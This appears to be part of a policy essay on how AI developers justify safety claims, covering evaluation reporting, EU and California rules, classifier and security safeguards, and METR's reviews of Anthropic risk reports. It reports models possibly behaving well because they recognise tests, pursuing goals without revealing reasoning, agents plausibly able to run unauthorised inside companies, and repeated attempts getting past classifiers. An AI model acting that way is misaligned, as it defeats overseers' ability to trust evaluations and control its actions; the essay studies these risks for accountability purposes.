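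Secrecy is a much better explanation for leaving out questions and prompts than for leaving out which results would have changed the company's conclusion. A company would give an attacker almost no help by saying "we would have worried if the model had beaten the experts on two of these tests." The preference for overall judgement is a better excuse, but a company can form such a judgement and still say which result would have mattered most. The immaturity of the science doesn't justify saying less either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that the methods are not fully mature and that most evaluations of AI risk are biased towards underestimating the worst case. If so, a company needs a wider safety margin and should tell readers how wide it is.

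Third-party statements, which STREAM accepts in place of sensitive details, work best for matters of fact, such as how many attempts a model got. Readers need to know about the third party to judge how much to trust its statements. *Audit Cards* (2025) surveyed existing evaluation reports and found that most omitted the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. Greenblatt proposes that auditors give their own verdict on the company's decision as well as saying whether the testing was sound.

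Outside testers sometimes publish their own results, which lets readers check more than a company chooses to tell them. SecureBio tested an unreleased model on several biology benchmarks and compared it with human experts. It also corrected for refusals, since Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 had declined to answer between 35 and 90 percent of the questions in two of the benchmarks. Without that correction, refusing to answer looks the same as not knowing, and the difference matters if a user can get around the refusals.

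Newer reporting templates address some of the same points. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian government department ISED, government AI safety institutes recommend stating what an evaluation is meant to inform, which configuration of the model the evaluators tested and where errors might arise. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a prompt about how uncertainty over elicitation could affect the scores. It also mentions falsification conditions, but for trends and forecasts, whereas Stein-Perlman wanted them for the verdict on the model being released.

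### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to what Stein-Perlman wanted, though the information it calls for goes mostly to the regulator. The code is voluntary, because a company may show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), new models had to comply with the underlying rules from 2 August 2025, with enforcement starting on 2 August 2026.

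A company that follows the Code's safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a model report by the time it releases a model. It can take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim report and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Those conditions are close to a falsification condition, although the company need not commit to them before testing. The company must also explain how it elicited the model's capabilities, compare scores with human baselines where applicable, and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, while STREAM requires only one example.

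CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter went "far beyond current industry practices". But the public may see much less than the AI Office. A company has to publish only a summary, and only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. It may also remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office could therefore know exactly what would change a company's mind while outside researchers still had to guess.

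California's SB 53 differs in requiring companies to publish their reports, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out, but its requirements are less demanding. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, in the version in force from January 2026, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million, according to ZwillGen, another law firm, and a system card can satisfy the publication requirement. The developer must also describe in its safety framework how it defines and assesses its thresholds.

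The section doesn't explicitly require companies to explain how the results support the conclusion, or to say what would have changed it. It encourages them to match industry best practice but doesn't require it. The spring 2025 reports might therefore have largely satisfied the section despite their gaps. Its rule on redactions would have helped readers, though, because in 2025 they often couldn't tell whether a company was protecting a secret or hadn't bothered to write something down. A company that redacts part of a published document must describe and justify the omission as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

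A report published at release can also come too late, since the company's own staff may have been using the model for some time. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes that Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code require companies to report on the risks of such internal use. Under SB 53, large developers send summaries of their assessments of these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the public does not see them.

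SB 53 is also relevant to Stein-Perlman's charge that the companies were misleading. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A company accused of declaring a model safe on weak evidence would presumably argue that its judgement was honest and reasonable. If it lost, the fine would be small for the industry. Amendments to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

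## How did companies change their safety claims, and what do outside reviewers conclude?

No company appears to have responded publicly to Stein-Perlman's post. Companies did change their claims about biology, but the change began before he wrote it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out dangerous capabilities. OpenAI took the same position on ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, as did Google DeepMind on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August. xAI released Grok 4 in July and announced the following month that it too might be dangerous without safeguards. The most likely reason for the change is that the scores had become too high to explain away. By then the best models outperformed almost all expert virologists on questions in the experts' own specialities.

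Stein-Perlman described the shift in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*. A company can show that a system lacks dangerous capabilities, or that it is safe even if it has them. All four companies now relied on the second argument. They accepted that their strongest models might substantially help extremists, though not states, make biological weapons, and said that safeguards would prevent this. For that, a company has to stop people from misusing the model through its own service, mainly with classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous answers. It also has to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could run the model with the safeguards switched off.

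A company that argues this way has to show that its safeguards are good enough, and no longer that its model is below the capability threshold. This raises the same difficulty of interpreting scores. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI reported that the model's training averted bad answers to 88 percent of the prompts in one test set and 97 percent in another. Whether 97 percent is enough depends on how often an attacker can try. By the formula for pass@n, someone who gets through 3 percent of the time has about a 60 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 30 independent tries. OpenAI also used a monitor and banned offenders, but Stein-Perlman expected that people could open more accounts.

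### Were the new claims better supported?

Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable outline of their plans for preventing misuse through their own services, and decent evidence that their safeguards were fairly robust, though he did not think either had made a full, valid case for safety. Google DeepMind disclosed almost nothing, not even whether its classifiers blocked bad answers. xAI said it had deployed "filters" but did not describe them. It also said its models refused almost all harmful requests even without the filters, yet Grok 4 did not refuse direct requests about making the nerve agent sarin. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that xAI might have made its safeguards narrow on purpose.

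The security claims were weaker. Stein-Perlman thought models of the time called for level 3 on a five-level scale, because criminals might steal the weights and publish them. Google DeepMind claimed level 2, which he believed but considered too low. OpenAI said it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk but did not say which attackers it could keep out, and he guessed its security was slightly above level 2. xAI claimed to be secure against motivated non-state attackers, which he found very implausible.

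Anthropic said it was protected against organised criminals and corporate spies, which would have been adequate if true. But its security standard excluded insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic added this exclusion just before it had to meet the standard. Stein-Perlman presumes it did so because it could not meet the old one. The exclusion also weakens the claim about outsiders, since a hacker who takes over an insider's account can do whatever the insider could.

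He also warned that although some companies' safeguards seemed adequate "if enabled", it was unclear whether the companies applied them all the time. A year later Anthropic disclosed that it had not always applied its own. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were off for these chats from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and retroactively worsened its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Contractors are a far smaller group than the public, and the gap may have done no harm, but the safety claim did not cover them for eleven months. An argument that a model is unable to help with a weapon can't fail in this way,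 because it doesn't depend on filters.

### METR's review of a capability claim

Anthropic still used the older argument about the risk that AI would automate research. In its February 2026 Risk Report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR examined the argument in its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

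METR picked out the main claims and judged each on whether the company presented its evidence clearly and answered the questions it easily could (adequacy of information), whether the reasoning supports the claim (analytical rigour), and whether METR itself believes the claim, using evidence from any source (agreement). METR can therefore accept a conclusion while faulting the argument for it, as Stein-Perlman did when he criticised Meta's reasoning about cybersecurity. METR calls a flaw "significant" if it makes a claim meaningfully less certain, and "critical" if it is severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion.

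Anthropic's argument went like this:

1. AI research is the field Anthropic understands best, so it can serve as an early proxy for research in other dangerous fields.
2. Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
3. So the risk from automated research was very low.

Anthropic's models had saturated most of the relevant tests, so the company could no longer use tests to establish line 2. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members instead. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools and supporting software, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

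Five of the 16 participants at first gave a different answer. Anthropic messaged them to clarify, and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

METR objected that even a unanimous result would show very little, because sixteen people who each saw a 45 percent chance would have ticked the same box as sixteen who saw no chance. It recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in a percentage. It also doubted that staff could judge this well, since its own experiments with software developers had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers about AI's effect on people's work.

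The survey's wording may also have led people to give lower answers. Anthropic named the survey after ASL-4, the stricter level of safeguards that a high result would have triggered, and its label for the table with the crucial question mentioned capabilities "that we don't expect to see". It followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR considered these issues minor and found no reason to suspect strong pressure in the follow-up summaries it saw.

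The argument around the survey also had gaps. METR thought line 1 was probably true, but wanted Anthropic to argue for it and, ideally, to compare early signs of automation across fields. METR also pointed out that AI could be dangerous without fully replacing researchers. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction.

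METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied substantially on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field after months of public use. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report's evidence. Anthropic had reached the right conclusion without adequate support, and some of the best evidence did not exist when it released the model.

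Anthropic counted one of the five people it had messaged as a no, although that person never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct the count and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements, so METR dropped both points from an updated review. METR published the two versions together and recommended the original. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but allowed both versions without redactions.

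### Agreement on the risk, less confidence in the evidence

METR had judged Anthropic's earlier reports on sabotage more favourably. Sabotage here means the risk that a model's own harmful actions would contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explained in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Anthropic wrote the first of these reports as practice for duties it might later take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The table compares METR's verdicts.

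| METR's review | Anthropic's rating of the risk | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage, Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed that it was low; evidence clear and reasonably complete |
| March 2026: sabotage, Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed; several supporting claims weak |
| May 2026: automated research, Opus 4.6 | Very low | Agreed; the report's evidence inadequate |
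| October 2026: misalignment, models up to July 2026 | Low | Agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| November 2026: automated research, models up to July 2026 | Low | Agreed; the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

The five reviews cover different dangers and models, so they don't show a steady decline in the quality of Anthropic's reports. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the main disagreement was over whether Opus 4 could pursue bad goals "instinctually", without written reasoning that would reveal them. METR thought this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

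By March 2026, METR was more worried that Opus 4.6 behaved well in tests because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's alignment assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour, which suggested that it might have missed more. METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

Anthropic's next report, *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, broke the company's case on misalignment into eight numbered claims and divided two of them into narrower ones. Readers can therefore see which steps the conclusion depends on, which was rarely possible in the reports of spring 2025. The report also added a section on limitations, such as the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes, and updated the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical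 weapons.

The reasoning became clearer, but the evidence was still not strong. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic several times conceded versions of his objections without changing its conclusions.

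The section on automated research shows how much a threshold can depend on wording. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the commentator Brinsa (2026), compares this with the private version that METR had read and reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

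METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk was low but did not accept that the models were clearly below the early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement may have been true, but readers could not tell from it how close the models were to that threshold.

### Who controls the evidence?

Reviewers who start from a company's argument tend to examine the dangers and evidence that the company chose. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR instead built its own case about one danger, that AI agents inside a company might start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR combined this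 with its own tests to assess whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for small operations of this kind, but lacked the means to make them hard to shut down.

Independent testers also run out of hard tests. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement on earlier trends, mistakes it had seen the model make and a small amount of information from Anthropic, as well as the scores.

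Unlike with some of METR's earlier work, the companies had no right to approve the *Frontier Risk Report* before publication. But a company that disliked where the assessment was heading could have left the project silently, provided it had not yet approved the release of any of its private information. Companies could also redact private details. METR acknowledged that it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its decisions. According to its website, METR has also received access to models and free use of them from companies it assesses.

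Outside reviewers can get better access without readers being able to check more. From August to October 2026, Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and let it question researchers. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though figures of 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kinds are missing but have to trust METR about what that evidence shows.

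Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, thought checking companies' claims was the wrong priority. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that what companies say about losing control of AI is still "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove cleanly. She wanted companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then judge the risk for themselves. They could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.
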